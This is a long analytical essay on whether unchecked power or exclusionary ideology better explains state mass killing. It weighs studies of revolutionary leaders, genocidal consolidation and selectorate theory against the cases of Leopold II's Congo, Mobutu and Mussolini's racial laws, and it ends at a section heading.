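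Kim's explanation is that coups and revolutions favour different kinds of people. Officers who stage a coup already belong to the state. They usually want to replace its leaders and leave property and religion as they were, and they avoid long fights with other officers because a split army is bad for all of them. Revolutionaries have often spent years fighting to remake society. They took a risk that succeeded and may take another, and they have seen violence work for them.

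A revolutionary leader also tends to take power with a disciplined party and a loyal army that grew up around him, which a coup leader often lacks. These are means of ruling rather than character traits, so comparing the two kinds of leader does not isolate the effect of selection.

The gap between revolutionary leaders and other irregular leaders is also less certain than it appears in the main results. Kim reran the model after matching country-years on features such as income and conflict to make the two groups more alike. The estimated risk under other irregular leaders then rose sharply, and the odds under revolutionary leaders were only about twice as high. Both estimates have wide margins of error, so this does not overturn the finding, but it weakens any claim that coup leaders are safe.

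### A label that depends on success

Kim's list of revolutionary leaders comes from a dataset by the political scientist Jeff Colgan, who applied two tests. The leader had to take power through armed force or mass demonstrations, and his government then had to make dramatic changes in at least three of seven areas:

- how the country chooses its executive, and the executive's powers
- who owns property
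- relations between the state and religion
- the official ideology
- the state's name and symbols
- the official status of ethnicity and gender
- the existence of a ruling revolutionary council

In this dataset, only leaders from the founding generation count as revolutionary, so Lenin and Stalin qualify but Khrushchev, who fought in the Red Army as a young man, does not.

Most of this evidence dates from after the leader took office, which is a problem for a test of selection. Two colonels might seize power with the same beliefs and the same programme. One outmanoeuvres his rivals, nationalises the land, rewrites the constitution and creates a revolutionary council, while the other is blocked by his rivals at every step. Colgan's rules would classify the first as a revolutionary and the second as an ordinary coup leader. Kim's comparison therefore partly reflects how far rulers were able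 to impose their will.

A leader also keeps the same label throughout an unbroken term, so reforms in his fourth year can affect how his first year is classified. The line between revolutions and coups is also blurred. Kim's examples of killing after a revolution include Idi Amin's murder of Milton Obote's supporters in Uganda, but Amin was an army commander who took power in a coup.

The organisations matter just as much. Most autocrats face a dilemma, because an army strong enough to crush the opposition is also strong enough to remove them. Kim argues that this is less of a problem for revolutionaries because they have purged the old army or built a new one. He cites the ties between party and army in China, Cuba and Vietnam, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A ruler whose army will not turn on him has concentrated power in the sense used here, regardless of the constitution. Revolutionary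 leaders also last longer. About 40% lost office within five years, compared with about 70% of other leaders. Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II* describes a study of autocracies since 1900 in which Lachapelle and colleagues traced the durability of revolutionary regimes to the strong institutions that revolutionaries build.

Kim tried to rule out power as the explanation by adding measures of it to his model. The odds ratio for revolutionary leaders was about 4.7 when the model included limits on the executive and about 3.5 when it included the type of autocracy. Personalist dictatorships looked no more dangerous than party dictatorships, but both estimates were very imprecise.

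This is reasonable evidence that revolution is not just a stand-in for weak courts and parliaments, but poor evidence that power is irrelevant, because a score for formal limits does not measure whether soldiers would obey an order to arrest the president. If revolutions create unchecked rulers, those limits also mediate revolution's effect. Kim concludes that he cannot yet separate leaders' personal characteristics from the organisations they bring with them.

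### Killing after a decade in office

Revolutions are chaotic, and a new government with armed enemies might kill people regardless of who leads it. Krain's work on political openings gives some support to this explanation. Kim therefore divided revolutionary leaders' time in office into five-year periods and estimated the risk of such killing in each.

The odds for revolutionary leaders were about 4 times those for regular leaders in the first five years, with no clear increase in the next five. They were then about 8 times as high in years 11 to 15, 6 times in years 16 to 20 and 12 times in years 21 to 25. The interval for the last figure runs from about 1.4 to over 100, so the sequence of numbers means little. The general pattern is better supported, because 9 of the 17 killings began between the leader's tenth and twentieth years in power, when the turmoil of the takeover is unlikely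 to explain them.

Kim takes this as support for his view that revolutionaries are a different kind of person. But a fixed trait should have a fairly steady effect, and at least two other explanations fit the dip and later rise equally well. Ten years without serious opposition may have changed these men or removed whoever was restraining them. Or the leaders who survived for ten years may have been the most ruthless from the start. Nobody can choose between these explanations using a dataset of killings, because it has no information about the leaders' beliefs.

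Long-serving coup leaders would be a helpful comparison, but there are few cases during state failure, such as civil war or the collapse of a regime. For such periods, Kim's data include only ten country-years under non-revolutionary irregular leaders who had ruled for more than nine years. Two mass killings began in those ten country-years, compared with nine in 68 under long-serving revolutionary leaders. Two events are too few to establish a rate, but they provide no evidence that long-serving coup leaders are safer than long-serving revolutionaries during a crisis.

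### Revolutionaries with and without an exclusionary ideology

About half of the revolutionary leaders had an exclusionary ideology, and Kim estimated the risk for each group separately. Those with such an ideology had about 7.5 times the odds of regular leaders. Those without one had about 1.8 times the odds, which was not a statistically significant increase. The difference between the two groups was significant (*p* = .026).

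This is the study's most useful result for separating power from ideology. Both groups of revolutionaries had probably built loyal organisations while overthrowing the old order, so comparing them holds much of their power constant while ideology varies. On the face of it, an exclusionary ideology roughly quadruples a revolutionary's odds of starting a mass killing.

The true difference is probably less than fourfold. Kim used Harff's coding of ideology, which is partly a measure of power, so some of the difference may reflect how tightly each leader controlled his country. The result also doesn't rule out higher odds for the other revolutionaries, because their interval extends to about five times the odds of a regular leader.

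Kim also did not divide coup leaders or regular leaders by ideology. His comparison group combines tolerant governments with exclusionary ones that never had a revolution, including apartheid South Africa. His figures therefore cannot show whether an exclusionary ideology is more dangerous in a leader who came to power by revolution than in one who came to power by other means.

Leaders of violent revolutions had estimated odds 5.7 times those of regular leaders, compared with 2.5 times for leaders of peaceful revolutions, but the difference between the two groups was not significant. Kim also found no evidence that revolutionaries were dangerous only during wars. This counts slightly against the idea that they kill because they are under attack, though a leader can feel threatened in peacetime.

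### Revolutions that end in personal rule

A better design would cross revolutionary origins with the concentration of power. Colgan and Weeks (2014) did this for a different outcome, international conflict, in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*. They found that revolutions that produced personalist dictatorships were significantly more likely to lead to conflict with other states than revolutions that produced other kinds of government.

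In this explanation, revolution and personalist rule cause conflict together. Revolution brings in leaders who dislike the existing order and tolerate risk, and personalist rule then removes the institutions that could restrain or punish them. A risk-taker who answers to a central committee has a reason to avoid a reckless war, because he may lose his job over it. If the explanation is right, it makes little sense to ask whether the leader or the lack of limits caused the conflict, because both were needed.

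Colgan and Weeks also found that revolutions often end in personalist dictatorship. Revolution therefore confounds estimates of the effect of personalist rule, which is itself a mediator of revolution's effect.

War is different from moral contraction, however. A government can threaten a neighbour or fight over a border without changing its view of whose lives matter, and the previous government may also have cared little about the enemy's population. Risk tolerance alone could explain a leader's willingness to go to war, whereas killing an unarmed minority at home may involve much less risk and much more contempt. The argument about punishment is the most likely to carry over, since a party that can dismiss its leader over a lost war can also dismiss him over a massacre. But it may not want to, especially if its members share his ideology. Kim had the variables needed for a similar test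 on mass killing, but he added personalist rule as a separate control and did not estimate its joint effect with revolution.

### Killing to win power

In the accounts so far, a ruler escapes restraint and then kills. *Genocidal Consolidation* (van der Maat 2020) proposes the opposite order for some of the worst cases. In Rwanda, Cambodia and Mao's China, leaders purged powerful colleagues at about the same time as they killed huge numbers of civilians. This timing is odd because purges risk provoking coups, and massacres risk provoking uprisings and foreign intervention. A leader who only wanted to carry out an ideological programme would do better to defeat his rivals before killing civilians.

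Van der Maat argues that the massacre is a way for a leader to defeat his rivals. A leader who moves directly against an equally strong colleague risks an immediate coup. He can instead arm militias to attack an outside group, which rewards his followers and gives him a force that his rivals do not control. Local officials and police commanders then have to help, stand aside or resist. Resisting reveals whose side they are on and exposes them to attack, so most give in. Once a rival has lost his local supporters, the leader can purge him easily.

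Rwanda in 1994 is his clearest example. The Hutu leadership was split between hardliners and reformists, and for three days after the president's assassination the army and the Presidential Guard exchanged fire in and around Kigali. Militias loyal to the hardliners killed Tutsi in public, pressed Hutu bystanders into joining them and killed Hutu officials who interfered. Resistance was strongest where reformists dominated, but militias from neighbouring districts overwhelmed it. Within about two weeks the hardliners had used the genocide to gain control of the government, removing the reformist military command and prefects, the officials in charge of regional security.

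If this is right, concentrated power is partly a result of mass killing. A dataset with one entry per year would show Rwanda in 1994 with both a genocide and a hardline government in full control, and a researcher could easily conclude that the control made the genocide possible. Two other studies make the general pattern more believable. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that leaders make their institutions more autocratic to reduce threats from elites. *The onset of civil armed conflicts and personalization of power in dictatorships* (2026) argues that the outbreak of civil conflict gives dictators a chance to increase their personal control. In both accounts, unchecked power is a response to danger. Since danger also makes killing more likely, it may confound the relationship between power and killing.

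### Twelve cases

Van der Maat listed 31 campaigns since the Second World War in which a government killed at least 10,000 civilians a year, regardless of what the victims had done. In 19 of them, the government was attacking the population of areas where guerrillas were active, a brutal but familiar military strategy. His theory is about the other 12. Mao was responsible for three of these, and the rest include the killings under Suharto, Amin, Pol Pot and Milošević.

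To test whether rivalry came first, he used coups, failed coups and rumours of coups as signs of a struggle at the top. His data cover 2,564 country-years in non-democratic countries, excluding very small countries and developed ones. Signs of rivalry were present in 292 country-years, and six of the 12 campaigns followed them. That is a rate of 2.1%, compared with 0.3% without such signs. The association remained significant after he controlled for income, population, guerrilla war and the level of autocracy.

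Six cases on each side is weak support for a general theory. Van der Maat argues that most of the six campaigns without recorded coup activity also involved severe factional struggles, such as the one between Milošević and the reformists in Yugoslavia's communist party. He may be right, but a historian who looks for factions in a dictatorship will usually find some, so a fair comparison would require searching just as hard in years without a campaign. The contrast with guerrilla wars is also weaker than he suggests. Rivalry preceded those campaigns at 2.8 times the usual rate. That association was not statistically significant, but the two estimates are too imprecise to show that they differ.

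His evidence on purges is stronger. He counted the years in which a leader removed a named rival, such as a defence minister or the head of the secret police, who had armed supporters.

| Type of year | Years | Years with a purge | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass killing outside guerrilla war | 44 | 22 | 50% |
| The same leaders in other years | 87 | 3 | 3% |
| Mass killing in guerrilla war | 105 | 12 | 11% |
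| No mass killing outside guerrilla war, but a high estimated risk of it | 254 | 59 | 23% |

The row for the same leaders in other years matters most here because it holds the person constant. These leaders almost never purged colleagues in calmer periods, so a violent nature alone doesn't explain the purges. Something was different about the years of killing, but it need not have been a plan to win a power struggle. A leader who has come to believe that enemies are everywhere may attack both his colleagues and a minority. Kim quotes Nuon Chea, Pol Pot's deputy, explaining that the Khmer Rouge failed because "the enemy's spies attacked and sabotaged us from the start". For someone who thought like that, the purge and the massacre may have been a single policy.

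Van der Maat also tested whether the strategy works. He matched ten leaders who began such campaigns with 357 similar leaders who did not, and found that the ten were less likely to die violently or go to prison in the next five years. They were also less likely to be removed by insiders, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The comparison makes the strategy look safer than it is, because it leaves out any leader whose rivals killed him before his militias got going.

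Ideology may still be necessary. No campaign of this kind began in 286 of the 292 country-years with signs of rivalry, so most threatened dictators find another way to deal with their colleagues. Rivalry may help explain when a leader turns to mass killing, but it does not explain why he picks Tutsi or landlords as the victims, or why his followers accept the choice. Van der Maat leaves the role of ideology open and suggests that it may combine with rivalry. Massacre may be available as a tactic only to leaders with an exclusionary ideology. Testing that would require data on threatened leaders with and without such ideologies, and with only 12 campaigns, there would be very few in each group.

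Kim and van der Maat explain China's Cultural Revolution of 1966 differently. Kim presents it as a revolutionary's attempt to revive radical change 17 years after taking power, in keeping with the beliefs that brought him there. Van der Maat argues that Mao was fighting his deputy, Liu Shaoqi, amid an alleged coup plot, and used the Red Guards because rivals controlled much of the party. The accounts also disagree about how much power Mao had. If he was secure, he was an unchecked ruler acting on his ideology; otherwise, he was using that ideology to escape the checks that remained. His time in office cannot settle the question, because a dictator can rule for 17 years and still have colleagues capable of removing him.

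## Leopold II in Belgium and in the Congo

Kim could not separate revolutionary leaders from the organisations they brought into office. Leopold II ruled two countries at once, so comparing them holds the leader fixed. He was king of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909, under a constitution that gave an elected parliament a large share of power. From 1885 to 1908 he was also the personal owner of the Congo Free State in central Africa, where he shared power with nobody. He supported child labour laws in Belgium while growing rich on slave labour in the Congo. In *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, the political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2007) calls his rule of the two countries a "nearly-perfect natural experiment".

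### Labour laws and rubber quotas

In Belgium, Leopold backed a large road and railway building programme in 1886 to relieve unemployment. In 1889 he supported a law that banned the employment of children under twelve and limited older children to twelve hours a day. Bueno de Mesquita grants that this seems modest now but considers it progressive for its time.

Leopold declared in 1891 and 1892 that the Congo's land and raw materials belonged to the Free State. The new pneumatic tyre had created a huge demand for rubber, and wild rubber vines grew throughout the northern forests. He gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, exclusive rights over two river basins there and kept a majority stake in both.

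*Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) describes how the companies forced villagers to supply rubber. An agent counted the men in the villages around his post, and each man then owed about four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks. In one area, meeting this quota took about ten days out of every fourteen. Armed sentries whipped, imprisoned or killed men who fell short, or held their families hostage. Around a single post, the company imprisoned 44 village chiefs in July 1902. If a village resisted, the sentries could call in the Force Publique, the Free State's army.

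Force Publique soldiers had to produce a severed human hand for each bullet, to prove they had not wasted it. They earned low wages topped up by commissions, and according to Bueno de Mesquita they mutilated people indiscriminately to raise their count of hands. The companies' European agents also earned more when they delivered more rubber.

Leopold never visited the Congo, but he personally pressed his subordinates to increase production. In 1903 his government limited forced labour to 40 hours a month. *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo* (Roes, 2010) explains that officials in Brussels made clear that the new rules were meant to regularise existing practice and that revenue should keep rising.

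### Between three and ten million deaths

Lowes and Montero cite an estimate that 10 million people, about half the population, died between 1880 and 1920. Adam Hochschild popularised this estimate in his history *King Leopold's Ghost*. AM Digital's *Red Rubber*, an introduction to British government papers on the Congo, gives scholarly estimates ranging from 15% to half of the population. If 20 million people lived there at the start, as the 10 million estimate implies, that is 3 to 10 million deaths.

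The estimates vary widely because nobody knows the starting population, and officials did not record most deaths. Some historians, including Guy Vanthemsche, consider the data too poor to support the higher figures. Populations also shrink when people flee or have fewer children, and epidemics of sleeping sickness and smallpox killed many people in these years.

Roes accepts that a firm total is impossible but argues against blaming disease alone. Forced labour kept people from their fields and left them hungry and exhausted, which made them more likely to fall ill. The population also fell sharply in places the major epidemics missed. He cites a report on the Congo's wars after 1996 that attributed only 0.4% of an estimated 5.4 million deaths directly to violence. Bueno de Mesquita's statement that as many as ten million people "may have been killed" is misleading because the estimate includes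 deaths from hunger and disease.

### Why a small coalition makes neglect pay

Bueno de Mesquita uses selectorate theory, which he developed with three colleagues, to explain the contrast. The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader and some chance of sharing in the rewards of office. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Both groups are large in a democracy and small in a military junta. A dictator who holds rigged elections has a large selectorate but a small winning coalition.

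A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash or monopolies, which only they receive, or with public goods, such as roads and security, which benefit everyone. Suppose a ruler has 50 million francs to spend, enough to build a road network worth 40 francs to each of five million inhabitants, or four times its cost in total. If he depends on only 1,000 supporters, he can instead give each of them 50,000 francs, which they will much prefer to the roads. If he depends on two million supporters, the cash comes to 25 francs each, and they will prefer the roads.

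The relative size of the two groups determines how loyal the supporters are. If a coalition of 1,000 comes from a selectorate of a million, a supporter who helps a rival into power has roughly a one in a thousand chance of a place in the next coalition, so he stays loyal even if the ruler keeps much of the money. If the coalition is half the selectorate, he risks little by changing sides, so the ruler must spend nearly everything to keep people satisfied.

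In selectorate theory, a ruler with a small coalition risks his position if he spends his supporters' share on his subjects. He can spend the surplus as he likes, including on good works. Bueno de Mesquita names Lee Kuan Yew and Deng Xiaoping as public-spirited autocrats, but he thinks such people are rare and that most, including Mao, have bad ideas about how to help. The theory therefore implies that an unchecked ruler will lose little by being cruel, but not that every such ruler will be cruel.

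The theory fits the Congo less neatly than Bueno de Mesquita suggests. He describes Leopold's coalition there as tiny, just the king and his hired gunmen. But the gunmen could not hand the Free State to a rival owner, whereas the Belgian parliament and foreign governments could take it from Leopold, and eventually did.

### The dispute over the statistics

The theory's original tests also covered dozens of outcomes across many countries. Their measure of coalition size is closely correlated with standard democracy scores (about 0.8), so the tests needed to show that coalition size had an effect of its own. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found that the tests mistakenly controlled only for the part of democracy that coalition size could not predict. This credited everything the two had in common to coalition size, exactly as if democracy had been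 left out.

When Clarke and Stone corrected the mistake, 28 of the 70 published estimates lost their statistical significance and another five became significant in the opposite direction. The claimed gain of about 13.5 years in life expectancy from having the largest kind of coalition was more than four times too large.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), accepting the statistical point and running new tests that controlled for other elements of democracy. Coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods. The two sides disagree partly about what to control for. According to Clarke and Stone, Morrow and his colleagues had argued in private that democracy results from coalition size. If so, democracy is a mediator and should be left out. But Morrow and his colleagues had also claimed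 that coalition size matters independently of democracy, and testing that claim requires controlling for democracy.

This dispute does not matter much for the study of concentrated power, because a ruler whom nobody can stop would score low on both measures. A bigger limitation is that most outcomes were national totals and averages, such as savings, literacy and measles immunity. A government can do well on all of these while treating a small minority, or the people of a distant colony, as if their lives had no value.

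### Who made the Belgian reforms?

Bueno de Mesquita describes Leopold's Belgian coalition as large for its time, but only 137,000 of nearly six million people, a little over 2%, could vote when his reign began. Most of the workers the reforms protected were outside the selectorate. Under the theory, the government should have neglected them, and for decades it largely did. *Le travail des enfants en Belgique* (Loriaux, 2026) notes that official inquiries in 1843, 1870 and 1886 found children working throughout industry, including in mines and glassworks. Belga News Agency's *Compulsory education ended child labour in Belgium* dates the first law restricting the work of boys under twelve to 1884, 19 years into Leopold's reign.

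The 1889 law owed more to unrest than to the king. After a wave of strikes in March 1886, the government set up a Labour Commission (Deferme, 2000). The commission's proposals and the king's speech to parliament that November led to the law. A constitutional monarch gives such a speech on behalf of his ministers, so it is weak evidence of his own wishes. Parliament then had to debate and pass the bill. Velasco Mesa, in *La adaptación de la retórica contrarrevolucionaria en Bélgica (1886-1893)*, interprets the reforms of these years as a conservative response to mass strikes, similar to what Germany had begun in 1883.

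Bueno de Mesquita also credits Leopold with helping to give all men the vote. The Fédération Wallonie-Bruxelles, a public authority for French-speaking Belgians, attributes this reform to a general strike in April 1893 in which 13 people died. The reform gave extra votes to richer and better-educated men. A king who willingly enlarged the electorate would be a problem for selectorate theory, which holds that leaders prefer the smallest coalition they can get. A reform forced by a strike fits the theory better, because it also holds that leaders give way when they lack the means to defeat or buy off a threat.

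Leopold had real political power in Belgium and twice removed cabinets whose policies he disliked. Barbara Emerson, a generally hostile biographer, found that throughout his life he favoured relieving poverty. But the evidence that he made Belgium richer is poor. Bueno de Mesquita bases this claim partly on a regression of Belgium's fuel consumption from 1830 to 1991. His published coefficients imply that consumption grew by about 4% a year in other periods but only about 2% a year under Leopold.

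Limits on the king may still have mattered, since a parliament that makes the laws is itself a limit. But the comparison is less controlled, because Leopold's decisions in the Congo were his own, whereas the Belgian reforms were also the work of ministers, deputies and strikers.

### The same ruler but different subjects

The experiment changed the people Leopold ruled as well as the limits on his power. If he cared about Belgians but saw the Congolese only as a source of labour, he might have been a tolerable absolute monarch in Belgium, and a parliament in Brussels might have let him run the Congo much as he did.

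| | Government answers to a parliament | Ruler answers to nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects of the ruler's own nation | Leopold's Belgium | Mobutu's Zaire |
| Colonial subjects | The French Congo, and the Belgian Congo after 1908 | The Congo Free State |

Leopold's career covers only two of the four combinations of power and ideology. If the lack of limits caused most of the damage, Mobutu's Zaire should have resembled the Free State, and the colonies that answered to parliaments should have been much better. If contempt for colonial subjects caused most of it, Zaire should have been much better than the Free State, and the other colonies about as bad.

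### Mobutu

Mobutu Sese Seko seized power in 1965, five years after the Congo became independent, and ruled until 1997. He soon ended competitive elections, and he stole enormous amounts of foreign aid. Income per person stayed well below the African average, and Amnesty International's reports indicate more torture than in most of Africa. Because Mobutu was the same race as his subjects, Bueno de Mesquita concludes that racism is neither necessary nor sufficient to explain the Congo's problems, and that its institutions matter more.

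The comparison shows that a ruler doesn't need to be a racist to plunder a country. Coming from the same region as the ruler didn't help people much either. Mobutu came from Equateur, but Lowes and Montero report that his government invested only 1.5% of its budget there.

But a cause can be important without being necessary, as asbestos is for lung cancer. By Bueno de Mesquita's own figures, Leopold was responsible for millions of deaths in 23 years and Mobutu for hundreds of thousands in 32. The figure for Mobutu comes from a list on a website and deserves little trust, but Zaire had no equivalent of the Free State's rubber quotas. Racism may account for much of the difference, but so may the source of each ruler's money. Mobutu's came from copper and foreign aid, which required far less forced labour than Leopold's wild rubber.

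Mobutu's rule was not an independent test either, because he governed a country that Leopold had helped shape. Lowes and Montero interviewed 520 people in a town on the edge of the old Anversoise territory about the villages their families came from. Chiefs in villages inside the former concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected. Bueno de Mesquita points out that the Congo had a fairly democratic government at independence and that Mobutu dismantled it himself. That is a good answer for national politics, but less so for the villages.

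Bueno de Mesquita also chose Mobutu knowing how badly his rule had turned out. A fairer test would look at every African ruler with a small coalition and count how many behaved like Leopold. The comparison makes racism an unlikely explanation for the theft and neglect, but it doesn't show how much racism contributed to the killing.

### Colonies that answered to parliaments

France was a parliamentary republic, but it also handed much of its territory north of the Congo River to private companies. In *After Red Rubber*, Van Oost and Henriet describe abuses there similar to those on the Belgian side. Drawing on Catherine Coquery-Vidrovitch's history of the companies, they report that France restricted the companies' monopolies in 1910 after a public outcry, but that this had little effect in practice. Forced labour continued in the French colony well after its official abolition in 1946.

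Bueno de Mesquita holds that home governments restrained other colonial powers at least modestly, and that atrocities elsewhere did not reach the level of those in the Free State. He may be right, but a lower death toll in the French Congo would not prove that the French parliament saved lives, because the two colonies' rubber supplies also differed. Hardy rubber trees were more common in the French Congo, while the Free State relied on delicate vines that became harder to find as collectors used them up.

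The French case is consistent with selectorate theory, though it counts against the view that a parliament protects everyone under its rule. French deputies needed the support of French voters, and the people of the Congo had no part in choosing them. Limits on a ruler protect the people who share the power to impose them, and everyone else has to rely on those people caring about them.

Belgium took over the Free State in 1908, which placed the same population under parliamentary control. The government gradually replaced the forced labour tax with taxes in money. Yet in April 1910, a district commissioner led an attack on villages that had refused to collect rubber, reportedly killing 167 men, women and children. Van Oost and Henriet find that many of Leopold's officials kept their posts and that forced labour continued despite an official ban. They also find that officials argued with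 each other over how much violence was acceptable, after the government had publicly promised to behave better.

Roes finds little evidence of a sudden improvement in 1908, though he writes that Belgian rule gradually curtailed the worst physical abuse. This reduction is hard to credit to parliament alone, because the rubber in some areas had run out before the takeover. On this evidence, parliamentary control gradually did some good, but much less than the contrast between Belgium and the Free State would suggest.

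Missionaries and British campaigners also helped to force Leopold to give up the Congo by publicising the atrocities there. Some early critics were traders his monopolies had shut out, but others seem to have acted because they believed that Congolese lives mattered. That belief may be the only kind of limit on a ruler that protects people without a vote.

### Rubber, companies and a weak state

Rubber is another reason for caution about the comparison with Belgium. Belgium had a growing industrial economy to tax, while the Congo had little that a government could tax in money, and Leopold wanted it to pay for itself. The British consul Roger Casement, who had reported on the Free State, later wrote a similar report on rubber collection in the Amazon, where Leopold had no power. But forced labour doesn't always lead to violence on this scale. Roes notes that compulsory cotton growing later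 in the Congo was just as coercive but less brutal.

Lowes and Montero studied the effect of company rule by comparing villages just inside and just outside the Abir and Anversoise concessions. The borders followed river basins that Europeans had barely explored, so villages on either side were probably much alike beforehand. In surveys from 2007 and 2014, people from just inside were less educated, poorer and less healthy than people from just outside. Both sides had been under the same king and the same colonial racism, so the difference comes from the companies' rule. If anything, the comparison understates the harm, because state officials also collected rubber by force outside the concessions.

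Leopold could change the Congo's laws as he pleased from Brussels, but his state in the Congo was poor and thinly spread. Roes argues that historians have focused too much on the king's greed and that much of the violence was improvised locally. Agents with few supplies and no supervision raided villages for food as well as rubber, and they copied the methods of slave traders in the region. Armed sentries often had unchecked power over villagers. Leopold's own unchecked power contributed to this because nobody had the authority to demand that he spend money on courts or proper administration.

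### Cruelty without a plan to exterminate

Leopold wanted revenue, and historians have found no plan to exterminate the Congolese. His officials did threaten extermination to make people work. A district commissioner wrote in a letter that villagers who had cut down rubber vines must be beaten "into absolute submission or complete extinction". Harff's definition of genocide requires a policy of destroying a group, so it would probably exclude the Free State as a whole, even though its death toll may be larger than that of most cases on her list.

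The Free State is still not an example of concentrated power without exclusionary ideology. Roes describes a colonial elite that thought the domination of "inferior" races was natural, and courts that excused violence against Africans as necessary to uphold European authority. The stereotype of the "lazy native" served to justify forced labour as a form of education. These beliefs made deaths easy to accept, although the ideology did not require killing anyone.

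Power let Leopold exploit the people of the Congo, whose interests he seems never to have given much weight. There is no sign that owning the Congo made him care less about them. Greed was enough of a motive once nobody could stop him. A ruler whose AI systems did all the work might not have that motive, but he could be just as indifferent.

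## Mussolini's Italy before and after the racial laws

Leopold seems to have held his views of Africans before he owned any of Africa. In Fascist Italy, dictatorship came before official antisemitism. Benito Mussolini became prime minister in October 1922 and ruled as an open dictator from 1925, but his government passed no racial laws against Jews until autumn 1938, thirteen years later.

| Date | Mussolini's position | Treatment of Jews |
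|---|---|---|
| October 1922 | Prime minister | Equal rights in law |
| From 1925 | Dictator | Equal civil rights, but some institutions quietly exclude Jews |
| 1933–34 | Dictator | Confidential orders remove Jews from some posts |
| 1936 | Conqueror of Ethiopia, moving closer to Germany | Open attacks in parts of the Fascist press |
| Autumn 1938 | Dictator and ally of Germany | Racial laws |
| July 1943 | Dismissed and under arrest | The laws stay in force |
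| September 1943 to April 1945 | Head of a state that depends on the German army | Arrest and deportation to death camps |

### Jewish Fascists

Fewer than 50,000 Jews lived in Italy after the First World War, about 0.1% of the population. Sarfatti (2021), in *Wie ein Blitz aus heiterem Himmel*, notes that no part of Italian society was closed to them and some joined the Fascists at once. A list of the movement's 105 founders included six Jews, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Jew Elected Member of Directorate of Italian Fascist Party*. Shindler, in *Jewish Fascists*, writes that about 200 Jews took part in the March on Rome, the show of force that brought Mussolini to office.

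Several Italian Jews rose to high positions under the dictatorship. Guido Jung was finance minister from 1932 to 1935 and had 176 private audiences with Mussolini in twelve years (Klinkhammer, 2021, *Ohne Sehnsucht nach einem „noch blaueren Himmel“*). Guido Beer ran the prime minister's office. Renzo Ravenna was mayor of Ferrara until 1938. Margherita Sarfatti, Mussolini's lover for about 18 years, edited the regime's main journal for intellectuals.

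In October 1938 the Fascist Party had 10,125 members whom the state classed as Jews. Klinkhammer calculates that this was 21% of Italian Jews, compared with about 18% of all Italians. The national figure is doubtful because it is based on a party membership of 7.6 million. EHRI's *Anti-Jewish Legislation and Persecution of the Jews in Western Nazi Occupied Europe*, a teaching text from a European network of Holocaust archives, gives the party 2.5 million members, or about 6% of Italians. The larger membership figure probably includes youth groups and other affiliated bodies. On either figure, Jews were at least as likely as other Italians to be members.

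But membership is poor evidence of enthusiasm. Jewish membership rose sharply from 1934, when signs of official hostility were already increasing, and Klinkhammer suggests that some joined to protect themselves from the charge of disloyalty.

### Tolerance in public

Mussolini's statements about Jews were mixed from the start. In November 1922, four weeks after taking office, he wrote on an embassy report that the Hungarian ambassador was "a Jew and an idiot to boot". *Jews in Italy under Fascist and Nazi Rule* treats the remark as a signal to the diplomats who would read it. But in 1932 he described the Jews in his party as "good Fascists and good Italians", and in 1934 he declared that "there has never been antisemitism in Italy", as The Forward's *Il Duce's Own Idea* recalls.

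By then his government was already removing Jews from some positions. Capristo and Ialongo report in *Current scholarship on Italian Fascist anti-Semitism in honour of Michele Sarfatti* that the national academy had excluded Jews since it began in the late 1920s. Confidential orders to remove particular Jews from responsible posts date from 1933–34, and in early 1934 officials carried out at least four unofficial censuses to identify Jews.

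In April 1931 Lodovico Mortara, a rabbi's son and former justice minister, asked a Jewish colleague when a rabbi's son might hold that office again. The colleague replied that high state office was already closed to Jews. He was wrong in the short run, since Jung became finance minister the following year.

"Power first, ideology later" therefore describes the official doctrine accurately, but not Mussolini's private attitudes. He had some contempt for Jews when he took office, but he also gave a Jewish minister control of the country's finances, which would be unlikely if he had a settled plan to persecute Jews. Sixteen years after he took office, a prejudice he could set aside when it suited him became state policy, and historians disagree about why.

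### What the laws did

In July 1938 the government published a manifesto asserting that Italians were Aryans and that Jews did not belong to the Italian race. A census on 22 August then counted Jews separately from other Italians. The CDEC Foundation's *What's in a name* (2021) calls it the regime's first nationwide act of discrimination against Jews, and the first to treat them as a race rather than a religion. The census found 58,412 people of wholly or partly Jewish descent, including 10,380 foreigners.

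Decrees in early September expelled Jewish pupils and teachers from schools. They also revoked citizenship granted to foreign Jews since 1919 and gave foreign Jews six months to leave Italy. The main decree, of 17 November, banned marriages between Jews and "Aryan" Italians and dismissed Jews from public employment. Anyone with two parents "of Jewish race" counted as a Jew, so practising Catholics with Jewish parents lost their jobs too. Jews also had to leave the armed forces and, soon afterwards, the Fascist party.

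Jewish families with military or Fascist honours could apply for an exemption. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Italy Bans Jews as Fascist Party Members* reported at the time that 3,522 of about 15,000 families had one. An exemption let them keep only their property and some kinds of private work. Exempt Jews still could not teach, serve in the army or work for the state.

The racial laws were a moral contraction that deprived tens of thousands of people of their livelihoods and standing as citizens within about four months. A dataset of mass killings would barely reflect this contraction until 1943.

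### The German alliance

Renzo De Felice, whose 1961 history dominated the subject for decades, argued that for many years Mussolini was not an antisemite, and that he changed course from late 1936 largely for political reasons, including the alliance with Germany. Michaelis, in *On the Jewish Question in Fascist Italy*, likewise finds that Mussolini made little use of antisemitism in his first fourteen years in power and then chose to align himself with Nazism, though probably not under Hitler's influence.

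EHRI reports that historians now agree that Mussolini decided on the racial laws himself, without direct German pressure. The open campaign did grow along with the German alliance, but the confidential removals of 1933–34 came earlier, when Italy and Germany were rivals over Austria. Italy also expelled Jewish children from state schools two months before Germany did.

However, an alliance can matter even without any pressure, because it changes what a ruler stands to lose. In 1933 and 1934 Mussolini twice received Chaim Weizmann, a leading figure in international Zionism, and hoped to use the movement to gain influence in Palestine. Klinkhammer argues that the invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 ended those hopes and that Mussolini then had no more use for his Jewish contacts. From 1936 he largely stopped receiving even Jews who supported him.

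### Racism at home and a new kind of Italian

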